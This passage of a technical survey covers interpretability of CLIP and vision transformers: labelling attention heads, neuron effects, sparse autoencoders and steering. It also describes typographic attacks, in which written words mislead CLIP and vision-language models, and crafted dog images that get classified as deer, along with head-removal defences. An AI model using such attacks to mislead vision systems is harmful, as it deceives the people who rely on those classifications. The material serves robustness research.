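Other heads specialise in seasons, textures or written letters. Gandelsman and colleagues searched for images that produced similar outputs from a single head. Searching with the colour head returned black-and-white objects for one picture, while searching with a counting head returned images of two objects. The counting head may respond to numerals as much as to quantity, since Basile and colleagues found it highly active on both handwritten digits and photographed house numbers.

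Many heads have no such theme. The top five descriptions for head 4 in layer 21 are of dogs, a bridge, the letter R, dramatic skies and castle walls. Such a head may have no coherent role, or may have one that no description in the pool captures. Its role might also be interpretable only in combination with other heads.

### Does a label fit the whole head?

Five descriptions might cover only a small part of what a head does. Basile and colleagues tested this on the same 64 heads by finding each head's first principal component, the direction in which its outputs vary most. They chose five descriptions for that direction alone and compared them with TextSpan's five for the whole head. The two lists were extremely similar for the letter head but differed considerably for other heads, whose roles seemed to be spread over several components.

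In the late layers of the vision transformers studied, the first component accounts for only about 10 percent of a head's variance on average. So even where the lists agree, most of the head's variation probably lies in other directions. The label could still be right, because a head for letters, for example, would need many directions to tell the letters apart, and all of them could fit the same label.

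Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, studied those other directions without images. They applied singular value decomposition to each head's matrix $W^{l,h}$, which gives 64 pairs of directions. In each pair, the head reads one direction from the residual stream and writes the other back. They described each direction that a head writes with a few concepts. In the head that TextSpan had linked to seasons, the strongest direction matched winter clothes and bare trees. In the place head, one of the strongest matched surfing and southern California.

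This supports the head labels, because it can't come from a quirk of the image collection. But the two methods aren't fully independent, since both use CLIP's text encoder. The new method also favors concepts that resemble those it has already chosen, which makes coherent lists more likely. The weights show what a head can write, but how often it does so depends on the images and the attention weights.

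*Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) questions whether the head is the right unit, arguing that CLIP learns far more concepts than it has heads, so each head must encode several. For the convolutional version of CLIP, it analyses pairs of one neuron and one head instead. *Pruning the Paradox* (2025) keeps the head as the unit but scores how consistently each head's descriptions fit a single concept, because TextSpan returns a list of texts and people must then name the theme.

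### Removing a misleading background

If a head really carries information about place, removing it should make CLIP rely less on the background. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto pictures of land or water. CLIP often mistakes a landbird on water for a waterbird. They labelled the heads by hand from TextSpan's lists, then replaced the contributions of every head for geographical location or type of scene with averages. As a control, they removed ten random heads in each of five trials and kept the best result. These are the accuracies, in percent, for the worst of the four combinations of bird and background:

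| Model | Unchanged | Location heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 45.6 | 57.5 | 52.3 |
| ViT-L-14 | 47.7 | 72.9 | 57.7 |
| ViT-H-14 | 37.2 | 43.3 | 37.0 |

In ViT-L-14, overall accuracy rose from 73.1 to 84.2 percent, with the gains concentrated where the background was misleading. Accuracy rose from 47.7 to 72.9 percent for landbirds on water and from 66.2 to 77.8 percent for waterbirds on land, but hardly changed for birds in their usual surroundings, as one would expect if the heads carried background information. The labels were less useful in the largest model, where the worst group gained only six points. The random control also raised the score for ViT-L-14 by ten points, so some of that model's improvement may not depend on choosing the right heads.

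Gentile and colleagues repeated the experiment on ViT-L-14, setting the location heads to zero instead of to their averages. Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.9 to 68.0 percent, which broadly confirms the original result. Removing only the background-related directions inside the heads raised it to 70.6 percent, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it to 45.1 percent.

Basile and colleagues ranked the heads of a large OpenCLIP model by how well their outputs tracked the full image vector within the space spanned by a task's class names, then kept only the top 5 percent of heads and set everything else to zero. Average accuracy over ten datasets was 73 percent, compared with 70 percent for the whole model and 33 percent for random heads. On handwritten digits, accuracy rose from 54 to 84 percent. For some tasks, then, a few heads contain the information CLIP needs, and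 including the rest of the model's output lowers accuracy.

### Segmenting objects without training

Adding up the contributions from each patch shows which parts of an image raise its score for a given text. Gandelsman and colleagues turned these patch scores into a heatmap for each image's class name, subtracted the average heatmap over all class names, and applied a threshold to separate the object from the background without extra training.

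On 4,276 ImageNet pictures with hand-drawn outlines, this method classified 75.2 percent of pixels correctly, with a mean IoU of 54.5 percent. Heatmaps made from raw attention weights scored 65.7 and 43.8 percent. The best earlier results were 70.3 percent of pixels, from GradCAM, and a mean IoU of 47.5 percent, from a different method.

The good segmentation scores suggest that most patch tokens in the last four layers still describe their own location, at least in photographs with one main object. This was not guaranteed, because by those layers a patch token has exchanged information with every other patch many times and could have come to represent something elsewhere in the picture.

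### Neurons that act through later heads

The MLP blocks' direct contributions are close to constant from image to image, so they do little to distinguish one picture from another. A neuron can still matter, because it also writes to the patch tokens and later heads carry that information to the CLS token. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, measured this route. For neuron $n$ in layer $l$, they calculated

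$$\phi_n^l(I) = \sum_{l'>l}\sum_h\sum_i \left(p_i^{l,n}\, \alpha_i^{l',h}\right)\left(P\, W^{l',h} w^{l,n}\right).$$

The neuron's activation on token $i$ is $p_i^{l,n}$, and $w^{l,n}$ is the fixed vector it writes. If a neuron has an activation of 2 on the ball patch and a later head gives that patch an attention weight of 0.5, this route contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1 times the fixed vector in the second bracket. The neuron's second-order effect is the sum of all such routes. It leaves out routes through later MLP blocks and any influence the neuron has on where later heads attend.

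An ordinary ablation would include those routes, but other neurons often encode the same concept and can compensate for a missing one. In layer 9 of OpenAI's ViT-B-32, replacing the neurons' activations with averages left ImageNet accuracy at 52.3 percent. Replacing only their second-order effects cut it to 29.6 percent, because later layers could not compensate. The lower figure therefore measures how much information takes this route, and it overstates how badly the network would do without the neurons.

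Each neuron's second-order effect was significant for fewer than 2 percent of images. The effect pointed in roughly the same direction across those images, so the researchers could replace it with one fixed direction of varying strength and lose almost no accuracy. They then wrote each direction as a weighted sum of a small set of text vectors. With 128 texts per neuron, accuracy came close to the original model's.

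The texts suggest that many neurons are polysemantic. One neuron's list includes "yacht", "motorhome" and "cabriolet", along with a pinstriped suit and the neck folds of a bullmastiff. The vehicles could belong to one broad topic, like those Goh and colleagues found in the convolutional version of CLIP, but the dog is harder to explain that way.

Gandelsman and colleagues used these overlaps to fool the model. To make CLIP mistake a dog for a deer, they found neurons that helped distinguish the two classes, took words favouring "deer" from those neurons' descriptions, and generated pictures of dogs that included the things those words named. On average, 22.7 of 100 pictures fooled CLIP, compared with 0.3 when they used random neurons and 3.3 when they chose words for their similarity to the difference between the two class names. For four other pairs of classes, the success rate was 5 to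 8 percent. Although most of the pictures failed, the descriptions seem to capture associations that affect CLIP's answers.

The neurons also gave slightly better segmentations than the heads. Segmentations made by averaging the activation maps of the 200 neurons most relevant to a class classified 78.1 percent of pixels correctly, compared with 76.5 percent for the earlier head-based method.

### Models without a text encoder

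Most vision transformers have no text encoder, so researchers can't compare a head's output with words directly. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, got around this by translating each component's output into CLIP's space. Their first program, RepDecompose, works backwards through a model's calculations and splits the final vector into contributions $c_i$ wherever the operations are linear. A second, CompAlign, learns a linear map $f_i$ for each contribution by minimising

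$$1 - \cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\, z_{\mathrm{CLIP}}\Big) + \lambda \sum_i \left\| f_i^T f_i - I \right\|.$$

The first part is small when the translated contributions add up to a vector that points the same way as CLIP's image vector, $z_{\mathrm{CLIP}}$. The second part keeps each map close to a rotation, so that it can't make a minor feature of a component look like a major one.

The translation is rough. For DeiT, a transformer trained on ImageNet's labels, the researchers could check it against descriptions based on the model's own class vectors. On average, 18.5 percent of a component's ten descriptions matched exactly. Random choices from 1,000 classes would match about 1 percent of the time, so the maps preserve some information, but an individual label could easily be wrong.

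Balasubramanian and colleagues found that features and components often don't match one to one. A component can encode several features, and many components can encode the same feature, particularly in models trained on ImageNet. They therefore scored every component for every feature instead of giving each component a single role. Replacing the last few layers' contributions with averages cut ImageNet accuracy to zero in CLIP and DINOv2, but doing so in the models trained on ImageNet required replacing more than half of the layers.

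They also repeated the Waterbirds test on a cleaned version of the dataset, removing the ten components most specific to location. Worst-group accuracy, in percent, rose in all six models:

| Model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Captions | 50.7 | 74.4 |
| DeiT | ImageNet labels | 73.3 | 81.5 |
| Swin | ImageNet labels | 83.4 | 87.1 |
| MaxViT | ImageNet labels | 77.7 | 81.4 |
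| DINO | No labels | 80.0 | 91.1 |
| DINOv2 | No labels | 96.7 | 97.8 |

CLIP gained by far the most, but it also had the most room to improve. The gains for Swin and MaxViT are smaller than the ten points ViT-L-14 gained when random heads were removed in the earlier experiment, so they are weak evidence that the scores identified the right components. *Head Pursuit* applies a related method to models that generate text, and reports heads that reliably produce words for names, colours or feelings.

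## Why written words mislead CLIP

In a typographic attack, someone writes a word on an object or a picture, and CLIP names the word instead of the object. The attack requires no access to the model, and OpenAI pointed out in 2021 that it needs only pen and paper. Researchers have since traced much of the failure to a few attention heads.

### Measuring the attack

Goh and colleagues measured the attack on RN50x4, the convolutional CLIP model in which they had found the Spider-Man neuron. They wrote the same text at eight fixed positions on each of 1,000 ImageNet validation images, then classified the images with a linear probe on CLIP's activations. Without the text, the probe classified 74.2 percent of the images correctly. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the probe's top prediction to the target class.

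| Text | Target class | Pixels changed (%) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59 | 95.4 |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33 | 62.2 |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44 | 46.5 |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 6.99 | 36.4 |

The team had picked these texts because they looked promising, so the success rates don't show how well an arbitrary word would work. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) had an image-editing model add a randomly chosen class name to each photograph, for example as a neon sign or a billboard. Five CLIP transformers of different sizes named the written word for 31 to 37 percent of the images and the object for 55 to 62 percent. The largest model did best, but only by a few points.

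### Neurons that respond to a thing and its name

Goh and colleagues found three of the four attacks in the table by looking for neurons that were sensitive to particular text. One neuron responds to piggy banks and also to "price", "cheap" and dollar signs. Another responds to waste containers and to the words "trash" and "garbage". This suggests that the written word activates a neuron that normally indicates the object, and the classifier can't distinguish the word from the object.

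The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive, because adding text to a picture changes many activations at once. A direct test would add the dollar signs while holding the piggy-bank neuron at its original value. If the attack still worked, the neuron would not be necessary for it. The waste-container neuron also responds to necklaces, so other neurons must contribute to the probe's "waste container" classification. The team found the "shark" attack by searching through short class names, without looking for a matching neuron, yet it worked better than two of the attacks they had found by examining neurons.

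### Separating spelling from appearance

In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) asked whether CLIP's ability to read can be separated from its ability to recognize objects. They first used only the image encoder to match photographs to pictures of written class names. The top match was correct for 10.6 percent of ImageNet photographs, compared with about 0.1 percent by chance. So the image encoder represents a picture of a word somewhat like a photograph of the thing it names.

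But CLIP can also read meaningless strings of letters. Given a picture of a random string, it picked the right string out of 20,000 in 62 percent of cases, compared with 76 percent for real words. It had probably never seen most of these random strings, so it must have some ability to recognise spelling without relying on meaning.

The researchers then trained a matrix $W$ to remove spelling from CLIP's image and text vectors. Training pulled together the vectors of a photograph with and without a word written on it, and pushed apart the vectors of a word written in an image and the same word entered as text. A penalty on $\|I - WW^T\|$ kept the matrix close to an orthogonal projection, so that it discarded some directions and left the rest undistorted. The final version reduced CLIP's 512 dimensions to 256.

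In an invented example, the vectors have three coordinates, which represent the look of an apple, the look of a pizza and the spelling "pizza". A photo of an apple labelled "pizza" has the image vector (2, 0, 3). If the text vectors are (1, 0, 0) for "apple" and (0, 1, 1) for "pizza", the inner products are 2 for apple and 3 for pizza, so CLIP classifies the photo as pizza. Dropping the third coordinate leaves 2 for apple and 0 for pizza.

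On 180 photographs of objects with misleading labels, the projection raised accuracy from 49.4 to 77.2 percent. The training images had contained only computer-generated text, so the projection had not just learned what the labels in these photographs looked like. Accuracy on photographs with added words also rose, from 33.0 to 40.6 percent, but accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 56.7 to 50.4 percent. Accuracy at matching a picture of a real word to the right text fell from 76.3 to 1.4 percent.

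This shows that spelling and appearance are largely separable in CLIP's final vectors, but not which parts of the network add the spelling information.

### Finding the heads that pass on text

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked for those parts in five OpenCLIP transformers. They wrote the name of a wrong class on each photograph and trained two linear probes on the CLS token at every layer, one to predict the object and one the written class. Accuracy on objects rose gradually through the network, while accuracy on written classes stayed low through the early layers, climbed steeply in the second half and passed 99 percent by the last layer. The attention layers produced the increases, but the MLP blocks tended to reduce accuracy.

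They therefore scored each head by how much of the CLS token's attention went to text. For a set of images $\mathcal{D}$, the score of head $i$ in layer $\ell$ is

$$T_{i,\ell} = \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \frac{\sum_{t \in \mathrm{text}} A_{i,\ell,t}(x)}{\sum_{t} A_{i,\ell,t}(x)},$$

where $A_{i,\ell,t}$ is the attention weight from the CLS token to patch $t$. The sums leave out the attention that the CLS token pays to itself. Suppose a head gives 0.6 of its attention to the CLS token, 0.3 to patches with text and 0.1 to other patches. That image adds 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 to the score.

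The scores were calculated on 10,000 photographs with text added at the bottom centre. A few heads, all in the second half of the network, scored far above the rest. A head that always attends to the bottom of the picture would also score highly, so a high score alone does not show that a head carries text.

Hufe and colleagues then tested each head's effect, starting with the highest-scoring head, by setting its contribution to the CLS token to zero and leaving the patch tokens alone. They kept a head in the circuit only if removing it improved accuracy on attacked images. The search ended when accuracy on normal images had fallen by one percentage point, or when removing heads had failed to help ten times in a row. The table gives accuracy before and after removing the final set of heads, in percent. The photographs come from 100 ImageNet classes, and in the reading test the model has to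 choose the right word from a short list.

| Model | Heads removed | Attacked photographs | Normal photographs | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9 → 66.8 | 74.4 → 75.0 | 55.5 → 25.0 |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9 → 72.2 | 79.8 → 79.5 | 65.8 → 35.5 |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1 → 75.3 | 83.7 → 83.4 | 63.5 → 51.3 |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7 → 68.8 | 83.2 → 82.6 | 65.1 → 51.4 |
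| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9 → 78.6 | 85.1 → 84.7 | 74.8 → 54.5 |

The search was designed to keep normal accuracy from falling much on these classes, so results on other datasets are a better check. The largest losses there were 1.7 points on aircraft and 1.2 on food, both for ViT-L. Reading ability fell, as expected if the heads carry text, but it didn't disappear, so the circuit is incomplete. The attack also still worked on some images. In ViT-L, removing the heads recovered about 20 of the 28 points lost to the attack.

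In a second experiment, Hufe and colleagues adjusted the heads instead of removing them. They set the attention that the CLS token pays to itself to a chosen value $\alpha$ and rescaled the rest to add up to $1 - \alpha$. In the example above, raising $\alpha$ from 0.6 to 0.9 cuts the attention on text from 0.3 to 0.075. Raising $\alpha$ made the attacks less effective, and lowering it made them more effective. Together with the ablations, this is good evidence that these heads carry information from text to the CLS token and that the attack depends on this information.

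Finding the text with separate software and blurring it is a simple alternative defence. It gave higher accuracy on attacked images than removing heads did in all five models, with almost no effect on normal images. But blurring has to run on every image, while removing heads adds no computation once someone has found them. Removing heads also worked on a medical version of CLIP. Misleading text lowered the model's accuracy on one melanoma dataset from 84.1 to 62.1 percent, and removing heads brought it back to 81.4 percent.

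### A better score for heads

Attention shows where a head takes information from, but not what the information is. Liu and colleagues therefore combined the attention weights with the content of each patch. Let $A_j$ be the CLS token's attention to patch $j$, and $V_j$ the strength of that patch's value vector along some direction. The head's output along that direction is $F = \sum_j A_j V_j$. If $s_j$ is the attention score before the weights are made to sum to one, then

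$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j} = A_j (V_j - F).$$

If a text patch and an object patch each get half the attention and have values of 3 and 1, $F$ is 2 and the text patch scores 0.5 × (3 − 2) = 0.5. If both values are 2, the text patch scores zero, although it gets as much attention as before. Liu and colleagues averaged the positive scores over many random directions, so they didn't have to train a dictionary of features. They compared the results for patches with and without text.

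They then shifted the selected heads' attention from the patches to the CLS token. On the photographs that Materzyńska and colleagues collected, average accuracy across five models was 78.7 percent, compared with 67.6 percent when Dyslexify selected the heads using the same amount of data. Accuracy on normal photographs was almost the same for both methods, at 81.0 and 81.3 percent respectively.

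Suppressing four heads in ViT-H raised accuracy on a standard set of 1,000 attack images from 53.4 to 66.5 percent. Suppressing 15 raised it to 76.3 percent, and suppressing 24 gave no further gain. Four heads were therefore enough for more than half of the improvement, but no single head accounts for the failure.

*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, a later paper from the same group, suppressed heads one at a time and compared each head's effect with its score. The rank correlation was 0.57 in ViT-B and 0.35 in ViT-H, so a high score is only a rough guide to how much a head matters, although other heads may compensate for a single suppressed head.

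### Letter shapes or meanings?

These heads respond to the form of writing, even when no one can read it. *Label-Free Localization* replaced real words with scrambled letter shapes and scored the heads again. The two rankings were nearly identical in ViT-B, with a correlation of 0.98, and similar in ViT-H, at 0.79. A high score is therefore not enough to conclude that a head carries the concepts that the words name. In ViT-B, even a blank border gave a fairly useful ranking, which suggests that some of that model's "text" heads respond to borders in general.

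CLIP must connect spelling to meaning somewhere, because "trash" produces the answer "waste container", which shares no word with it. The head experiments don't show where. The patch tokens may already contain the meaning before the heads read from them, or later layers may derive it from the spelling, and removing the heads would stop the attack in either case. The written-class probe's 99 percent accuracy doesn't settle the question either, since a probe could distinguish 100 class names by spelling alone.

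The head experiments also don't confirm the explanation based on neurons, because Goh and colleagues found their neurons in a convolutional network, while the head ablations were all on transformers. Certain heads are part of the route from written words to wrong answers, but we don't know whether that route passes through a unit that represents both a piggy bank and a dollar sign.

### Newer vision-language models

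Many models that answer questions about images use an image encoder similar to CLIP's, but pass all the patch tokens to a language model. Hufe and colleagues warned that their defence might not help these models much, because it protects only the CLS token from text.

*Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024) confirmed that typographic attacks worked on the leading vision-language models of the time. *SCAM* (2025) found that versions of LLaVA and Gemma 3 with larger language models were harder to mislead. *SCAM* also cites a study in which models that read better were more susceptible, so better reading probably does not explain why the larger versions were harder to mislead.

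Liu and colleagues tested seven open models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 families on multiple-choice questions about images with misleading text. Accuracy ranged from 44 to 70 percent. Some errors must come from the difficulty of the questions, so these figures don't measure the effect of the text alone. All seven models date from 2025, and stronger models may do better.

Removing the heads that scored highest for text raised accuracy by at most 1.7 points, and by almost nothing in the larger InternVL model. The method scored heads by their effect on the first patch token, as a stand-in for the missing CLS token, so it may have picked the wrong heads. Alternatively, the text may reach the language model through so many patches that removing a few heads makes little difference.

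Permanently removing the ability to read would also make such a model much less useful, since people often ask about signs, labels and documents. *Label-Free Localization* tried a milder approach in CLIP, suppressing a head only when its output was unusually large compared with its output on images without text. With heads chosen by one of its two scores, this reduced the average loss on normal photographs from 1.0 to 0.2 points and kept most of the protection. But an unusually large output shows only that the picture contains text, not whether the user wants the model to read it. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an image encoder that takes written instructions, and reports that adding "Ignoring text, what is the object?" made it more robust to typographic attacks.

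## Sparse autoencoders applied to CLIP

A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary of directions from activations alone, so researchers don't have to choose beforehand which features to look for. In tests by Shi, Yang and colleagues, sparse autoencoder features affected a vision transformer's accuracy far more than single coordinates of its residual stream did.

### From activation to code and back

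The encoder turns an activation vector $e$ into a code $z$, which lists how strongly each dictionary entry is active. The decoder then rebuilds an approximation of the vector, $\hat{e}$:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(e - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{e} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, so the decoder is the earlier equation $a = zD$ with an added offset. The function $\sigma$, often ReLU, sets many entries of the code to zero. In the simplest version, training adjusts the matrices and biases to minimise

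$$\mathcal{L} = \|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the activations in the code, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Researchers usually fix the length of each direction at 1, because training could otherwise lower the penalty without making the code sparser, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions.

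The earlier example of fur, wheels and text can show the whole process. The activation vector has two entries, and the directions are (1, 0) for fur, (−0.5, 0.87) for wheels and (−0.5, −0.87) for text. Suppose that $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ is (1, 1), $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is zero, and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder. An image with only fur, at strength 2, has the activation vector (3, 1). Subtracting $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ leaves (2, 0), whose inner products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which gives the code (2, 0, 0). The decoder then returns 2 × (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (3, 1), the original activation vector.

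If the image also contains wheels, at strength 1, the vector is (2.5, 1.87). The inner products are now 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so the code is (1.5, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is (2.5, 1). The value for fur is too low and the value for wheels is zero, which leaves an error of (0, 0.87). Directions overlap much less in a real layer, but the same kind of loss occurs.

### Ways of keeping the code sparse

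The L1 penalty makes features look weaker than they are. If one feature of strength $s$ is present and its value in the code is $z$, the loss is $(s - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = s - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a feature of strength 2 gets a value of 1.8, and a feature of strength 0.2 or less gets a value of 0.

A top-k autoencoder drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activations. This avoids the shrinkage, but an image of an empty sky gets as many features as one of a crowded market. BatchTopK instead keeps the $n \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ vectors, so a complicated picture can use more than $k$ features.

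The training loss of a nested, or Matryoshka, autoencoder adds up several reconstruction errors. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) nests the dictionary. A small first group of entries has to reconstruct the vector alone, then a larger group that includes the first does the same, and so on up to the full dictionary. This pushes the early entries towards broad properties and leaves the details to later ones. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) instead varies the number of active entries, $k$, doubling it from one reconstruction to the next.

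Pach and colleagues checked whether nesting produces a sensible hierarchy by training on photographs of living things, with five groups of entries sized to match levels of the biological classification. For each entry, they calculated the depth in the classification of its top images' closest shared ancestor. The average depth rose as expected from 2.92 in the second group to 4.06 in the last, but it was 3.33 in the first group, which should have been the broadest and so had the lowest depth. The first group has only three entries, so this exception may not mean much.

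### A check against known curve detectors

InceptionV1 is a good network for testing sparse autoencoders because researchers already knew some of its features. Gorton trained autoencoders on its first five layers, with dictionaries two to eight times as wide as their inputs, then tested how the resulting features responded to drawn curves of many orientations and radii. Some features in mixed3b closely matched the known curve neurons. Others filled several gaps in that family by responding to orientations that no single neuron covered. The matches matter as much as the new detectors because a method that missed the network's best-understood features would be hard to trust elsewhere.

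Gorton also examined a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. Increasing the L1 penalty lowered the maximum activation of the mixed feature and raised that of the other two. This suggests that the mixed feature was an artifact of the autoencoder, although a strong penalty might also split something that is a single feature in InceptionV1. Gorton described the work as a very early report based on examples, and did not test how the features affect later layers.

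### Scoring monosemanticity

Nobody has a list of CLIP's true features to compare a dictionary with. Pach and colleagues therefore proposed a monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate an entry are to one another. The score of entry $k$ is a weighted average over pairs of images:

$$\mathrm{MS}^k = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde{a}_n^k\, \tilde{a}_m^k\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde{a}_n^k\, \tilde{a}_m^k}$$

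Here $\tilde{a}_n^k$ is the entry's activation on image $n$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity between DINOv2's vectors for the two images. (The published formula divides by the number of pairs, but the published scores reach 1.00, which in practice requires dividing by the weights.)

Suppose two koala photographs have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0 to a photograph of a truck. An entry that is fully active on the koalas and inactive on the truck scores 0.9. An entry that is fully active on all three scores (0.9 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0.3.

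Pach and colleagues trained their autoencoders on CLS tokens from a large CLIP transformer, ViT-L/14, after layers 11, 17, 22 and 23 and after the final projection. At the four layers, the dictionaries ranged from 1,024 entries, the width of the layer, to 65,536. In layer 22, the average score was 0.01 for the original coordinates, 0.17 for a nested dictionary of the same width and 0.23 for a nested dictionary four times as wide. The average fell to 0.18 in the widest dictionary, although its best entry scored 1.00.

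The comparison with the original coordinates overstates the advantage of the sparse features. The coordinates take both positive and negative values, so rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 gives most images a weight near the middle of that range. Their scores therefore end up close to the similarity of two random images, whatever their top images show. This probably explains why the scores hardly vary, with a mean of 0.0135 and a standard deviation of 0.0003. The gap was smaller when similarity was measured with CLIP instead of DINOv2, with scores of 0.48 for the coordinates and about 0.62 for the sparse features.

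In a user study, 71 people compared 1,000 pairs of entries. For each pair, participants saw the top 16 images for each entry and chose the set whose images looked more similar and focused on the same thing. The majority agreed with the score for about 56 percent of pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.1, and for more than 93 percent of those that differed by at least 0.8. The score therefore reflects how similar the top images look to people, but the study did not test weaker activations.

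Allowing fewer active entries made the features more monosemantic and the reconstruction worse:

| Entries kept per image | Variance explained (%) | Average monosemanticity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 60.6 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 66.8 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 74.9 | 0.07 |

The score also favours features with a consistent appearance. A feature like the Spider-Man neuron would probably score low when DINOv2 is used for scoring, even if it represented its subject perfectly.

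### Steering CLIP

A feature with consistent images may still have no effect on CLIP's output. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of 49,152 entries on the residual stream of ViT-B/32, a smaller CLIP model. They then fixed one entry's activation at a high value on every patch and measured how CLIP's probabilities changed over a list of 5,000 words. The steerability of feature $f$ is

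$$S_f = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I}\sum_{w}\big(\tilde{P}_i(w) - P_i(w)\big)^2,$$

where $P_i(w)$ and $\tilde{P}_i(w)$ are the probabilities of word $w$ for image $i$ before and after steering. If steering spreads all the probability evenly over $n$ words that started near zero, the score is about $n \times (1/n)^2 = 1/n$.

In a sample of 12,000 features from layer 11, 1,322 (11 percent) scored above 0.10, roughly the score for probability spread evenly over ten words. About 100 moved nearly all the probability to a single word. One of these produced "dragon", while an "apache" feature spread its effect over words related to helicopters. The score does not depend on what the words mean, so a feature that favoured "carrot" and "organization" equally would score as well as one that favoured two words for helicopters.

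Joseph and colleagues report that steering sparse features reached about 550 of the 5,000 words, compared with about 50 for the layer's original coordinates. They sampled a quarter of each, or around 12,000 features and 192 coordinates, so the features reached 11 times as many words with more than 60 times as many units. Individual features were no more likely to be steerable than individual coordinates, so the advantage comes from the size of the dictionary.

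They also tried removing features that represent a misleading property. On photographs of celebrities, CLIP's judgements of gender depend partly on whether the person is blond. For each layer, the team found features that were more active on blond people and set them to zero. Accuracy for the worst group rose from 77.8 to at most 81.1 percent, while removing random features made no difference. The published accuracies move in steps of 0.56 points, which suggests that the group has 180 photographs and the gain is about six of them. On Waterbirds, the same procedure raised worst-group accuracy only from 22.4 to 24.6 percent, or to 36.6 percent when the team allowed the other groups to lose up to four points of accuracy.

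The method worked better against typographic attacks. Removing 495 features from the last layer, about 1 percent of the dictionary, raised accuracy on Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs from 54 to 79 percent and lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points. A competing defence, which adds a learned token to the text prompt, reached 83 percent, and the two together reached 88 percent. Removing the features raised accuracy on two other collections by 4 and 6 points.

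*Prisma* (2025) describes an open-source toolkit that makes such experiments easier to repeat. It supports more than 75 configurations of pretrained image and video models, including CLIP and DINO, and has tools for recording activations, analysing circuits and training sparse autoencoders. It uses the same naming conventions as TransformerLens, a toolkit for language models.

Changes to CLIP's features also affect models that use CLIP as their image encoder. Pach and colleagues inserted an autoencoder with 65,536 entries between CLIP and the language model in LLaVA. They gave the model a blank white image, asked for a love poem, and raised the activation of a "pencil" feature on every patch. As the activation rose, the poem's subject shifted from love to pencils. When they lowered a "knife" feature, the model first described the knives in a photograph as wooden utensils and then omitted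 them.

To test the effect on more features, they steered each of 1,000 features and asked for a one-word description of the white image. Steering raised the average similarity between the answer and the feature's top images from 0.212 to 0.259. Mismatched pairs of images and class names scored 0.185 and correct pairs scored 0.283, so steering moved the answers from about a quarter to about three quarters of the way up this range. They fixed each feature's activation at 100 on every patch, which may be far outside its normal range. The result shows that the features can control the answer, but it is weaker evidence of how much they contribute to an ordinary one.

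### Testing a feature by intervention

LLaVA received the reconstructed vectors in that experiment, so its answers could change because of the reconstruction error as well as the chosen feature. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) separate the two effects. They encode and reconstruct a vector, record the error, change one value in the code, decode again and add the error back. In the toy example with fur and wheels, setting fur to zero gives (1, 1), and adding the error of (0, 0.87) gives (1, 1.87). The vector changes only along the fur direction, and the vector stays the same if the code is not changed.

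Using this method to change features for a bird's markings predictably changed the species that a classifier named. In a segmentation task, suppressing a feature for sand or grass removed that label but preserved the rest of the scene. Both results fit the features' names, although a name may still be too broad or too narrow. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) notes that the precise visual meaning of sparse features is still hard to establish and proposes reconstructing the visual change that an intervention causes.

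Stevens and colleagues also found features in CLIP that resemble the region neurons Goh and colleagues described. One feature, from a dictionary of 24,576, responds to the skyline of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement of Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. Another responds to the Brandenburg Gate, German football shirts and Oktoberfest. The DINOv2 feature that most closely matched the Brazil feature was also active on the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activated it most showed lamps.

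The Brazil feature is good evidence that transformer versions of CLIP also group images by subject, because a skyline and a flag have no shape in common. The comparison with DINOv2 fits the idea that training on captions encourages such features, but a few selected examples can't show how common they are or that DINOv2 lacks them. The examples also don't show whether the feature responds to the written word "Brazil", as an abstract concept neuron would have to.

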